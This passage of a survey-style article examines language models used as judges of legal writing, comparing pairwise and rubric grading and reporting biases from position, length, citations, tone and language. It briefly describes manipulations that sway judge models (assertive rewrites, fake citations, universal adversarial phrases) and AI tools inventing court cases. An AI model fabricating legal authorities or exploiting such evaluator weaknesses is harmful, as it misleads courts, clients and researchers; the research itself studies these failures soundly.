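| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2 | 44.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0 | 53.3 |

With rubrics, four of these five models did worse than guessing. GPT-5.4 did so largely because of deductions. It gave the "intermediate", "good" and "excellent" texts an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 positive points, which is the intended order, but then deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points, leaving totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Without the deductions, the share of tasks on which "excellent" scored above "intermediate" rose from 37% to 83%. GPT-5.4 may have found faults that were not there. The more ambitious texts may also have contained more errors, in which case the deductions reflected real faults that the intended order does not account for.

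The high win rates in the table do not show that the models agree with lawyers. For each task, Yang and colleagues compared the model's ranking of the three levels with the lawyers' ranking in the same format. For GPT-5.4, the mean correlation was 0.375 with comparison and 0.200 with rubrics. Two rankings of three items without ties can only have a correlation of 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so a mean of 0.375 means the model's ranking often differed from the lawyers'. GPT-5.4-mini matched the lawyers better, at 0.611 with comparison and 0.242 with rubrics.

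Some of that agreement may come from the texts' surface features. Yang and colleagues tried to predict each preference from seven such features, including word count, sentence length and the number of headings. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, their predictions scored 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.67 for the lawyers and 0.57 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4-mini, which agreed with the lawyers more than GPT-5.4 did, was therefore also easier to predict from surface features.

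### How much of the advantage is length?

The texts at the higher levels were also longer. The median "excellent" text was about twice as long as the "intermediate" one for the same task, and in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons the text intended to be better was the longer one. A program that always picked the longer text would have chosen the intended text much more often than the lawyers or Claude Opus 4.8 did. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the intended text 89% of the time, so it also chose the longer text about 89% of the time.

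To separate the effect of length from that of other differences, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers. They kept the "excellent" text of each pair and had Claude write a new version of the other, at the same lower quality setting but longer than the "excellent" text. If the "excellent" text had 1,500 words and the other had 800, the new version would have about 2,200, making it 700 words longer instead of 700 shorter. Over 300 such pairs, the win rate of the "excellent" texts fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, so most of the lawyers' choices went to the text that the prompt had meant to be worse.

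A simple model divides the original advantage into two parts. Let L be the number of percentage points that come from being longer, and Q the number that come from everything else. If being shorter hurts the "excellent" text exactly as much as being longer helped it, then

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 13.3, and adding them gives Q = 7.0. Length is therefore linked to about 66% (13.3/20.3) of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. On this model, the "excellent" text would win 57% of comparisons against a rival of equal length. The 66% estimate is rough because there were so few lawyers, and its 95% interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

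The result also depends on the assumption of symmetry. If being shorter lowers the "excellent" text's win rate by only 8 points, perhaps because lawyers dislike padding in the new rival, then Q is 1.7, and length accounts for 18.6 of the original 20.3 points, or 92%. If being shorter lowers it by 18 points, Q is 11.7 and length's share falls to 42%. The experiment cannot show which of these is right, because two win rates cannot determine three unknowns.

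Even a share of 66% would not prove that the lawyers were biased. Legal analysis often gets longer because it covers more exceptions and addresses more of the other side's arguments, which a client would want. When Claude expanded an "intermediate" memo to 2,200 words, it may have added useful analysis that made the new rival better than the old one. L would then include a change in quality. The original comparisons also give little sign that lawyers simply preferred longer texts. They chose the intended text in 64.0% of pairs when the difference in length was smallest and in 65.7% when it was largest, at more than 960 words. Yang and colleagues suggest, however, that the lawyers may have responded to which text was longer rather than to how much longer it was.

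The study did not repeat the reversal with judge models, so it does not show how much of the models' advantage would remain under the reversal.

*Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a survey, calls pairwise comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics for ordering texts by quality. It also makes two objections to the design of *JudgmentBench*. The first is that the prompts raised or lowered all dimensions of quality together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they treat, and rubrics capture those differences. The second is that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers. Yang and colleagues partly answer the first objection with an extra experiment, which had no lawyers as judges, on texts that were strong on some dimensions and weak on others. GPT-5.4 put the better profile first in 58% of comparisons and 45%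 of rubric markings, a gap close to the one for the original texts.

*JudgmentBench* also does not test which format is better at detecting legal errors in court opinions. None of the six dimensions is legal accuracy, and the prompts made the weaker texts shallower and less complete but did not instruct Claude to misstate the law. The two opinions on Chen, by contrast, are almost the same length and differ in whether the sentence is lawful.

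### Winners between equal texts

The main argument against comparison is that it magnifies differences that do not matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They recorded which of two chatbot answers the judge model preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style, without changing its facts or correcting its errors, and ran the judge again. In the pairwise format, the rewritten answer won in about 35% of cases. When the judge marked the two answers separately, from 1 to 7, the order changed in only 9%.

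A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never change its order, so a low rate of change does not by itself show that a judge is good. In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues therefore tested whether judges could detect faults. They wrote prompts with three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as a number of paragraphs or a list of required words, and used answers that broke between none and three of them. When the style was plain, both comparison and separate marking usually identified the better answer. When the faulty answers had an assertive tone, the accuracy of comparison fell sharply, especially with one or two broken instructions, while the accuracy of separate marking stayed stable. This suggests that separate marking resisted the style without missing the faults.

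The same material included pairs in which both answers followed every instruction and differed only in style, so the right verdict was a tie. When the models marked the answers separately, they gave both the same mark in 85% to 93% of these pairs, depending on the model. When they compared the answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties.

The faults in this study were easy to define, and an unlawful sentence is harder to spot than a missing paragraph. Comparison is more vulnerable than absolute scoring to some kinds of manipulation, but not all. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* cites work in which comparison resisted universal adversarial phrases better than absolute scoring did. These phrases raise the mark of almost any text that contains them.

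When a judge has to pick a winner, its choice can also change from one run to the next. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, in random order. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority verdict for the pair, and for more than a quarter of the pairs, over 20% did. When the models marked the answers separately, the average marks for the two answers in a pair differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 with one model and 0.36 with the other, yet a single comparison would have produced a winner in nearly every case. On average, it took 11 repetitions for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from all 50.

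Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, so the share of minority verdicts would probably be lower for texts that differ more. Removing randomness from the models' output reduced that share to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Separate marks were also noisy, as a single mark had a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, several times the gap between the answers.

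A rubric can make marks much steadier. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), 73% of repeated gradings by judge models were identical. But marks can be repeatable because every text gets nearly the same one, and the essay marks in that study never distinguished between the writers at any level of guidance.

Two texts can get the same mark even when one is better. The answers in Yagubyan's study averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room at the top of the scale to separate them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, the judge, GPT-5, could give any mark from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. In a set of 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, it gave both answers the same mark 59.8% of the time, but declared a tie only 3.9% of the time when it compared them directly. In 3,662 of the pairs, the marks were equal but the reference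 ratings favoured one answer, and direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time.

The results were mixed for choosing among four answers. The study measured how much of the possible improvement over a random choice each method achieved. In an exploratory analysis of 3,741 prompts, separate marks achieved 20.7% and combined comparisons 51.3%, although almost none of the prompts had verdicts on all six pairs of answers. In a stricter test, where the judge compared all six pairs, separate marks did better. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, separate marks achieved 26.2% and comparisons 12.3%. With GPT-5, the figures were 79.8% and 68.6%, and the comparisons used about twice as much text. The stricter test covered only 100 prompts with the first judge and 40 with the second, but it suggests that comparisons may not work better in legal studies, which usually involve more than two systems.

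Both sets of findings arise because placing two texts side by side makes small differences visible, whether in the quality of the reasoning or only in the confidence of the tone. Comparison helps when most of the visible differences matter, and it does harm when polished writing hides a serious fault.

### Analysing each text alone before comparing

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this division in *The Comparative Trap*. Their ordinary cases were mainly 1,131 human verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, plus 358 chat pairs from RewardBench, where ties are not possible. Their misleading cases were 319 pairs from LLMBar, in which one answer looks good but fails to follow the instruction. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge model identified the better answer, using the RewardBench pairs as the ordinary cases. The last column gives results for PREPAIR,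 the method they propose.

| Judge model | Ordinary pairs: marked separately | Ordinary pairs: compared | Misleading pairs: marked separately | Misleading pairs: compared | Misleading pairs: PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.7 | 88.0 | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.9 | 96.1 | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4 | 88.6 | 95.8 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o | 90.2 | 93.9 | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 |

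All four models judged ordinary pairs better by comparing the two texts, and misleading pairs better by marking each text separately. Comparing also worked better on the MT-Bench pairs with every model, by 5 to 17 points. On the misleading pairs, marking's lead fell from 16 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 with GPT-4o, the strongest of the four. All four models are old, and the trend suggests that the lead may be small for current ones, at least on faults of this kind.

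The models often chose the faulty answer even after identifying its fault. Jeong and colleagues had a judge model list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before deciding, then read 100 of the explanations that led to a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the model had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it preferred.

PREPAIR therefore first has the judge model analyse each text in a separate call, without seeing the other. In a final call, the model receives both texts and both analyses and picks a winner. For the opinions on Chen, a model that had the statute could record that 18 months is below the minimum before it read the other opinion. The separate calls appear to matter, because when GPT-4o-mini wrote both analyses in a single call that contained both texts, its accuracy on misleading pairs was 68.7%, hardly better than plain comparison.

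The method's gains are large for weak models and close to zero for GPT-4o. It does not consistently beat separate marking on misleading pairs, and on the MT-Bench pairs it lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 67.2% to 64.1%. It needs few extra calls, though, because the researcher can reuse the analysis of each text. With ten systems, it adds 10 calls per case to the 90 needed to compare every pair in both orders.

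### What each format leaves out

Marking texts one at a time can hide small differences between them, since many texts receive the same mark. A rubric also limits the evaluation to what its author thought of in advance. And a mark can badly misstate how good a text is. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* reports that, in the Polish procurement exam, a judge model gave 85 to 90 points out of 100 to three judgments that the exam committee had failed with 8 to 37.

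A rubric gives a mark for each criterion, which a reader can check. If an opinion loses points for the sentence it imposes, a lawyer can open the statute and see whether the deduction was right. Yang and colleagues regard this as a reason to keep rubrics even though theirs recovered the intended order poorly, and they suggest giving readers the rubric as a guide while they compare. A preference records only which text won. The judge may have chosen it for the consistency of its reasoning, its law or its style, and a researcher who wants to know which has to collect a separate verdict on each. A written explanation is a poor substitute, because the explanations that Jeong and colleagues read often conflicted with the verdict that followed.

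Comparison also doesn't show how good any text is on its own. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* preferred the text intended to be better in 67% of comparisons, but a law firm can't learn from that figure whether it could send any of the texts to a client. Faults that all the systems share are the hardest to see. Suppose five systems all rely on an outdated version of a statute, and every opinion they generate states the wrong sentencing range. The judge model still picks a winner in each pair, and the win rates can be the same as if all five had stated the law correctly.

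## What besides quality sways the judge model?

A judge model can also pick a clear winner between two equally good opinions because of a text's place in the prompt, its length or the look of its citations. Researchers call the effect of such a feature a bias when it pushes verdicts in a consistent direction, regardless of the quality of the texts. To test for a bias, they change only that feature, keep the content the same and check whether the verdict changes.

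Zheng and colleagues ran the best-known early tests in 2023 with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part chat questions. They also measured how often judge models agreed with people. Six chatbots answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. On the first part of each question, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, GPT-4 agreed with a human reader 85% of the time, and two human readers agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including those cases lowers the figures to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for guessing. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two chatbots were almost equally good, and nearly always when one was far better. These results come from general chat questions and may not hold for court opinions.

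### Position

Zheng and colleagues tested for position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showing each judge model the two very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65.0% of pairs, favoured the first answer in 30% and favoured the second in 5%. GPT-3.5 kept its verdict in 46.2% of pairs and Claude-v1 in only 23.8%. Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2% when the researchers renamed the assistants, so part of its preference was for the name "Assistant A". Adding three examples of good verdicts to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, at four times the cost.

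Newer models lean much less towards one position on average. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) gave judges each pair in both orders and measured how far the first text's win rate was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 12.5 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for the small open model Qwen 3 8B.

The direction of position bias also varies between models. The 2023 models mostly favoured the first text, but some recent small models favour the second. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, order affected 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's comparisons. In both orders, the model chose whichever text came second in 794 of these comparisons and whichever came first in one. Researchers therefore can't correct for position by assuming the first text has an advantage.

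An average lean near zero can hide a large effect of order, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had 20 model set-ups decide real appeals after reading an argument for each side, then reran the same cases with the order of the parties reversed. The table gives results for five set-ups, in per cent.

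| Model deciding the case | Outcome changed when the order was reversed | Party presented first won |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.2 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17.2 | 50.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 18.1 | 43.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4 | 35.3 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8 | 51.3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-nano have the same average bias towards the first party, just over one point. But reversing the order of the parties changed about one in nine outcomes for Gemini and more than half for GPT-5-nano, making GPT-5-nano no more consistent than a coin toss for each run.

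Presentation order matters most when the texts are close in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found this with six small models that compared reading passages and student essays. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judge models compared chatbot answers that contained advertising, where the better answer is largely a matter of taste. On average, 31.4% of verdicts did not favor the same answer after the order was reversed, and the rate was 24.4% even for the most consistent model. Legal opinions that two versions of one system write from the same facts are likely to be similarly close in quality.

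Reasoning before the verdict helps small models. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 with its reasoning mode off and on. Turning reasoning on raised the model's consistency from 83% to 91% when the order of the two answers was swapped.

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count a split verdict as a tie, which can raise or lower accuracy. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 4.7 points overall. On the misleading pairs from LLMBar, it lowered every model's accuracy, by 3 to 13 points. Those pairs have a clear right answer, so each tie replaced a verdict that had been right in one of the two orders. Combining judging in both orders with a stronger prompt left fewer ties and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 7.5 points.

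### Length

Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias with 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then inserted the new version above the original, so a list of five items became one of ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%, or two of the 23.

Crude padding now usually makes a text lose. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) added empty wording to one of two otherwise equal answers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the shorter version in more than 99% of comparisons, and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 92%. Small models remain more vulnerable. When Jayarao and colleagues had another model lengthen the worse answer in each pair, Qwen 3 4B's consistency was 74% without reasoning and 83% with it.

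In ordinary use, though, the longer text usually has more content, so a preference for length is harder to interpret. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) fitted a regression that uses differences in length, citations and content to predict which of two answers to a scientific question wins. The regression estimates how much a typical difference in length (one standard deviation) changes an answer's chance of winning when the other measured features stay the same.

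Judge models gave length more weight than people did on the SciArena dataset, and less on ResearchQA. In SciArena's 12,249 comparisons by researchers, length had no significant effect on human choices, but the judge models Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers. In ResearchQA's 169 comparisons by experts with doctoral training, one standard deviation of extra length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 points for the experts, but by only 6 to 11 points for Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

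Adding a sentence to the prompt to counter length bias had little effect, leaving at least 97% of each model's verdicts unchanged. A fourth judge model, Skywork, which its developers trained specifically to evaluate answers, showed no significant preference for length in either set, so training may affect length bias more than the wording of the prompt does.

*Reliability without Validity* found almost no relation between length and verdict on general test questions, with correlations below 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. That result may not carry over to legal documents like those in *JudgmentBench*, where the lawyers' preferences reversed when the texts' relative length did. Word count alone can't show whether an opinion on Chen is longer because it recites the facts twice or because it explains how much the admission of guilt should reduce the sentence.

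### The judge's own output

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour text it generated. Zheng and colleagues looked for it by comparing each judge's win rates with those from human readers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a rate 25% higher. But both also favoured some other chatbots, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, so the researchers drew no conclusion. A cleaner test would require rewriting the same answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which is difficult.

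One explanation is that judge models favour text that is easy for them to predict, whoever wrote it. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, describe earlier research that supports this idea. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(hₜ | h₁ … hₜ₋₁))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, and the probabilities are the same as those the original GPTScore uses. A three-token text with a total probability of 0.01 has a perplexity of about 4.6, roughly as if the model had chosen among 4.6 equally likely tokens each time. If judge models favour predictable text, they could also favour text from related models, and could prefer an opinion made of stock phrases to one that states an unusual but correct ground for the sentence.

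Researchers can limit the effect of a judge's preference for its own output by designing the comparison carefully. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), GPT-5.1 was the judge but also wrote both texts in every pair, so this preference could not favour either one. The study also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 mark a sample of 50 queries. Its average mark for faithfulness to the sources was 0.860, and GPT-5.1's was 0.879. The similar averages are mildly reassuring, but the sample was small and the marks were absolute scores rather than pairwise choices. In Shi and colleagues' study, self-preference is less of a concern when the judge compares two of the three opinions from the same language model than when it compares one of them with the opinion from the older BART system. Researchers can also use a panel of judge models from several developers.

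### Citations and other signs of authority

*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tested deference to authority by adding a fake citation to the worse of two answers. In its example, the worse answer is wrong about which of two decimals is larger, and the added citation is to an impressive-sounding mathematics book that doesn't exist. The citation doesn't improve the answer, so the judge should still prefer the other one.

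Appeals to authority can also sway models that reason before answering. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) added statements citing an authority to wrong answers and found the models more susceptible on factual questions than on questions of preference. On one preference dataset, accuracy rose by 8%, perhaps because the citation prompted the model to check the answer more carefully.

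Labels can have a similar effect. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached labels to the answers in each pair and then swapped them. On creative writing, GPT-4o's preference shifted by 16 percentage points towards whichever text was dated 2025 rather than 1950, and Gemini's shifted by 4. In another set, the label "Expert" shifted GPT-4o's preference more than "Human" did. A researcher can delete labels from the prompt, but can't remove an opinion's citations without changing the text being judged.

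Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of citations alone. They took 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and made two versions of each answer. Both gave the same answer and evidence, but one ended with a block of citations that repeated the source sentences already in the text. The correct verdict was a tie. GPT-5.5 picked the version with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

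They then varied what they added. Each table cell gives the percentage of comparisons won by the version with the addition, then the percentage won by the plain version. The rest were ties.

| Addition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full citations | 74.5 / 0.2 | 51.5 / 0.0 | 46.8 / 0.0 |
| Names of sources only | 58.8 / 0.0 | 28.2 / 0.0 | 9.5 / 0.0 |
| Evidence text without sources | 0.0 / 83.8 | 0.0 / 1.2 | 0.0 / 16.5 |
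| Empty wording | 0.0 / 99.5 | 0.0 / 99.8 | 0.0 / 92.2 |

Much of the effect comes from naming the sources. Texts that repeated the evidence without naming its source gained no advantage, and with GPT-5.5 they usually lost the comparison.

Such a preference can distort a ranking of systems. In another test, two systems gave the same full answers, but only one included citations. GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations in 371 of 400 comparisons and judged the rest ties, a win rate of 96% if ties count as half. The win rate was 68% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and 50% with DeepSeek, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the judge and the material.

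Decorative citations mattered mostly in comparisons that would otherwise have been close. When Zhao and colleagues added the citations to an answer that left out a necessary step in the reasoning, all three judges chose the complete answer without citations at least 99.5% of the time. The judges also mostly rejected a wrong final answer despite its citations. Those errors were visible from the question and the texts, but an invented precedent may not be.

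Hou and colleagues tested whether judge models respond to the validity of citations or only to how they look. They altered the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the web addresses, so that each reference linked to the wrong source, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points. Impossible future years did less damage than incorrect past ones, which would be surprising if the models were checking whether the references could be real. The experts, who could open the sources, penalised answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list, but the judge models, which could not open them, showed no comparable penalty.

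Legal authority is part of an opinion's content. A court that sentences Chen under Article 263 has to identify that article, so a judge model is right to give credit for the citation. But suppose the 18-month opinion also cites a similar case in which a higher court approved the same term, with a date and case number. This could be the best argument in the opinion if the case is real and relevant, and it makes the opinion worse if a language model invented the case. A judge model without access to a legal database can't distinguish a real case from an invented one.

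Invented authorities are common in real litigation. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, more than 800 of them involving licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). AI tools also cite real cases for points they do not support, or rely on decisions that a higher court has set aside.

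These cases show that false authority gets into legal writing. They are not evidence that judge models reward it, because no judge model was used to compare the filings. Zhao and colleagues found that judge models reward citations, but they tested general and financial questions with real sources. Together, these findings make it plausible that a judge model would prefer an opinion with an invented precedent, but a direct test would have to add invented precedents to legal texts.

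### Confident tone and persuasive argument

The most direct evidence on tone comes from Tripathi and colleagues, who found that rewriting a losing chatbot answer in a more assertive tone often led the judge model to prefer it. Suttle and Lillis studied a legal task, but they tested how models decide cases rather than how they evaluate opinions.

The study used 15 hard appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, on which the human judges had disagreed and there was no agreed right answer. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. The 20 model set-ups then read the facts, the legal question and one argument from each side, and decided which party should win. Each advocate appeared at random on either side, so each would win about half the time if the quality of advocacy made no difference.

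The study measures persuadability for a pair of advocates as

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won and n is the number of cases in which they met. If one advocate wins 75 cases out of 100, p is (75 − 25)/200 = 0.25, the distance between its win rate and 50%. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and 71% of cases, depending on the model that decided. Between the strongest and the weakest advocate, the range was 63% to more than 90%.

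A model can score low because it already favors one side of the case, or because it can't distinguish good arguments from bad ones. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had one of the lowest scores. But when Suttle and Lillis gave it only an argument against its earlier decision, it reversed that decision in 82% of trials, compared with 7% to 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This and its sensitivity to order suggest that its decisions were partly random.

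It is less clear how much of the persuasion came from legal content and how much from rhetoric. In one test, an advocate model argued against a copy of itself, and only one of the two had a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The one with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%, so content had some effect, although only one result was statistically significant on its own. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the judge models did. But the judge models consistently rated GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, and neither graduate ranked it last. The judge models may have been responding to features that the graduates did not consider important.

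A court's decision should not depend on which side has the better lawyer, so it is worrying if advocacy alone changes the outcome of a case. But a judge model comparing two opinions is supposed to favour the better reasoning, so the success of strong advocates is not in itself evidence of bias in evaluation. The effect of order is more relevant, because the order of the texts should not matter whether a model is deciding a case or comparing opinions.

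### Language

Zhou and colleagues had judge models choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to questions from MMMLU, a multiple-choice test in English and 14 other languages. When both answers were in the same language, the models were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in African ones. For Prometheus, a model built for evaluation, the gap between English and other languages was larger in the humanities (which include law in this test) and social sciences than in science and mathematics.

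When the two answers were in different languages, most models favoured the English one. The study measures this preference as a judge's accuracy when the correct answer is in English minus its accuracy when the correct answer is in the other language. A judge that is right 90% of the time when the correct answer is in English and 70% when it is in Chinese has a 20-point preference for English. Some models favoured the other language instead when the question was also in that language. Perplexity explained only part of the bias, because the model Zhou and colleagues examined still preferred English answers to Chinese ones that were equally predictable.

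Chinese criminal opinions are usually compared with other Chinese texts, so a preference for English can't favour one of them. But a judge model that looks dependable on English legal text may still make more mistakes on Chinese opinions. The gap in accuracy may differ from the one found with multiple-choice answers, which are far shorter than opinions. A language preference could sway the comparison in countries whose courts work in more than one language, and in any study that compares an original opinion with a translation.

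### When length and citations are signs of quality

Correcting for a bias can also remove information about quality. If a researcher uses a regression to remove everything that varies with length, a longer opinion loses credit for addressing a defence that a shorter one ignores. Citations are also relevant to quality, because they let the reader check a statement of law, and in many legal systems an opinion that cites no authority is defective.

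Zhao and colleagues measured this effect for citations. They wrote pairs of answers that both reached the correct result, but the answer with citations left out a step in its support, while the one without citations was complete. Two human readers both preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 pairs. The researchers then told the judge models to disregard citations, in increasingly strict terms. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each model chose the complete answer.

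| Instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Ignore citation format, length and polish in themselves | 99.0 | 91.0 | 82.5 |
| Put correctness first, then completeness of support | 99.0 | 71.5 | 79.0 |
| Declare a tie if both final answers are correct | 2.0 | 11.0 | 15.0 |

With the strictest instruction, every model declared a tie between answers with the same content, so the preference for decorative citations disappeared. But the models also declared ties when one answer was better, which is partly what the instruction told them to do. The third row is more informative because its prompt explicitly allowed the models to prefer the more complete answer, and Claude and DeepSeek still missed more than a fifth of the real differences.

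The equivalent instruction for Chen's case would be to declare a tie whenever two opinions impose the same lawful sentence. An opinion that explained the 42-month sentence would then tie with one that only stated it.

Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost differences with a two-step method. In the first call, the model records each answer's conclusion, supporting facts, reasoning and missing steps, without naming the sources. In the second call, it compares the records. With this method, the three models chose the complete answer 97% to 100% of the time, at more than five times the cost of a single call. Some of the judging may happen in the first call, since the record already lists what is missing.

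A legal version would have to keep the names of the sources, because the reader needs to know which article or case supports each point. It could drop the formatting, but it would have to record, for example, that an opinion cites Article 263 for a range of three to ten years. Someone would still have to check that the article gives that range.

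## Do judge models agree with lawyers?

Researchers most often check a judge model by having lawyers evaluate some of the same texts and measuring how closely the judgments match. Since 2025, they have run this check on court documents, legal research and law exams in several countries. The results range from near parity with attorneys to a weak correlation with law students, partly because the studies measure different things.

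### Three measures of agreement

Suppose a lawyer and a judge model each mark five generated opinions out of 10, and the pass mark is 5.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Judge model | 9 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Percentage agreement is the share of texts on which both raters reach the same verdict. If a lawyer passes only texts A, B and C out of five, and the model passes all five, they agree on three, or 60%.

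Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters kept their own pass rates but chose at random which opinions to pass. The lawyer passes 60% of the opinions and the model 100%, so pₑ = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and kappa is 0, where perfect agreement would give 1. A model that passes everything gives no information about which opinions the lawyer would fail.

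Rank correlation ignores the level of the marks and compares only the order. If d is the difference between a text's two ranks and n is the number of texts, Spearman's formula for rankings without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The two raters disagree only about whether A or B is best, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the marks themselves follow a straight line, is 0.93.

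The same ten marks therefore give 60%, 0 and 0.9. A high correlation shows that the model ranks the opinions much as the lawyer does, which is what a researcher needs to pick the better of two, but the model may still accept opinions that the lawyer rejects.

### Chinese court documents

In *CaseGen*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) had language models draft four parts of Chinese court documents: the defence statement, the facts, the legal reasoning and the judgment result. GPT-4o marked each draft from 1 to 10, with the original text as a reference. To check GPT-4o's marks, three experts who had passed China's national legal qualification exam marked 600 drafts by the same criteria. These drafts came from three systems, each of which wrote all four parts for 50 cases. Agreement among the experts, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.428 to 0.539, depending on the part.

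The reported Spearman correlation between GPT-4o and the experts is 0.750, compared with 0.375 for ROUGE-L and 0.250 for BERTScore. The GPT-4o figure appears to measure agreement on the order of three systems rather than on the marks of 600 individual documents. The published average marks from GPT-4o and the experts put the systems in the same order for defence statements and legal reasoning, a correlation of 1. For the facts and the judgment result, two neighbouring systems swap places, a correlation of 0.5. The four correlations average exactly 0.750. Four random orders would reach that average only about 2.5% of the time, so the match is probably not luck, but it does not show whether GPT-4o and a lawyer would give a particular draft similar marks.

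The experts' average marks sometimes differed considerably from GPT-4o's. The experts gave the judgment results written by Qwen2.5-72B an average of 6.02, and GPT-4o gave them 4.46, although GPT-4o's average covers all 500 cases in the collection. *CaseGen* suggests that the experts understood the legal context better, while GPT-4o could only compare each draft with the reference.

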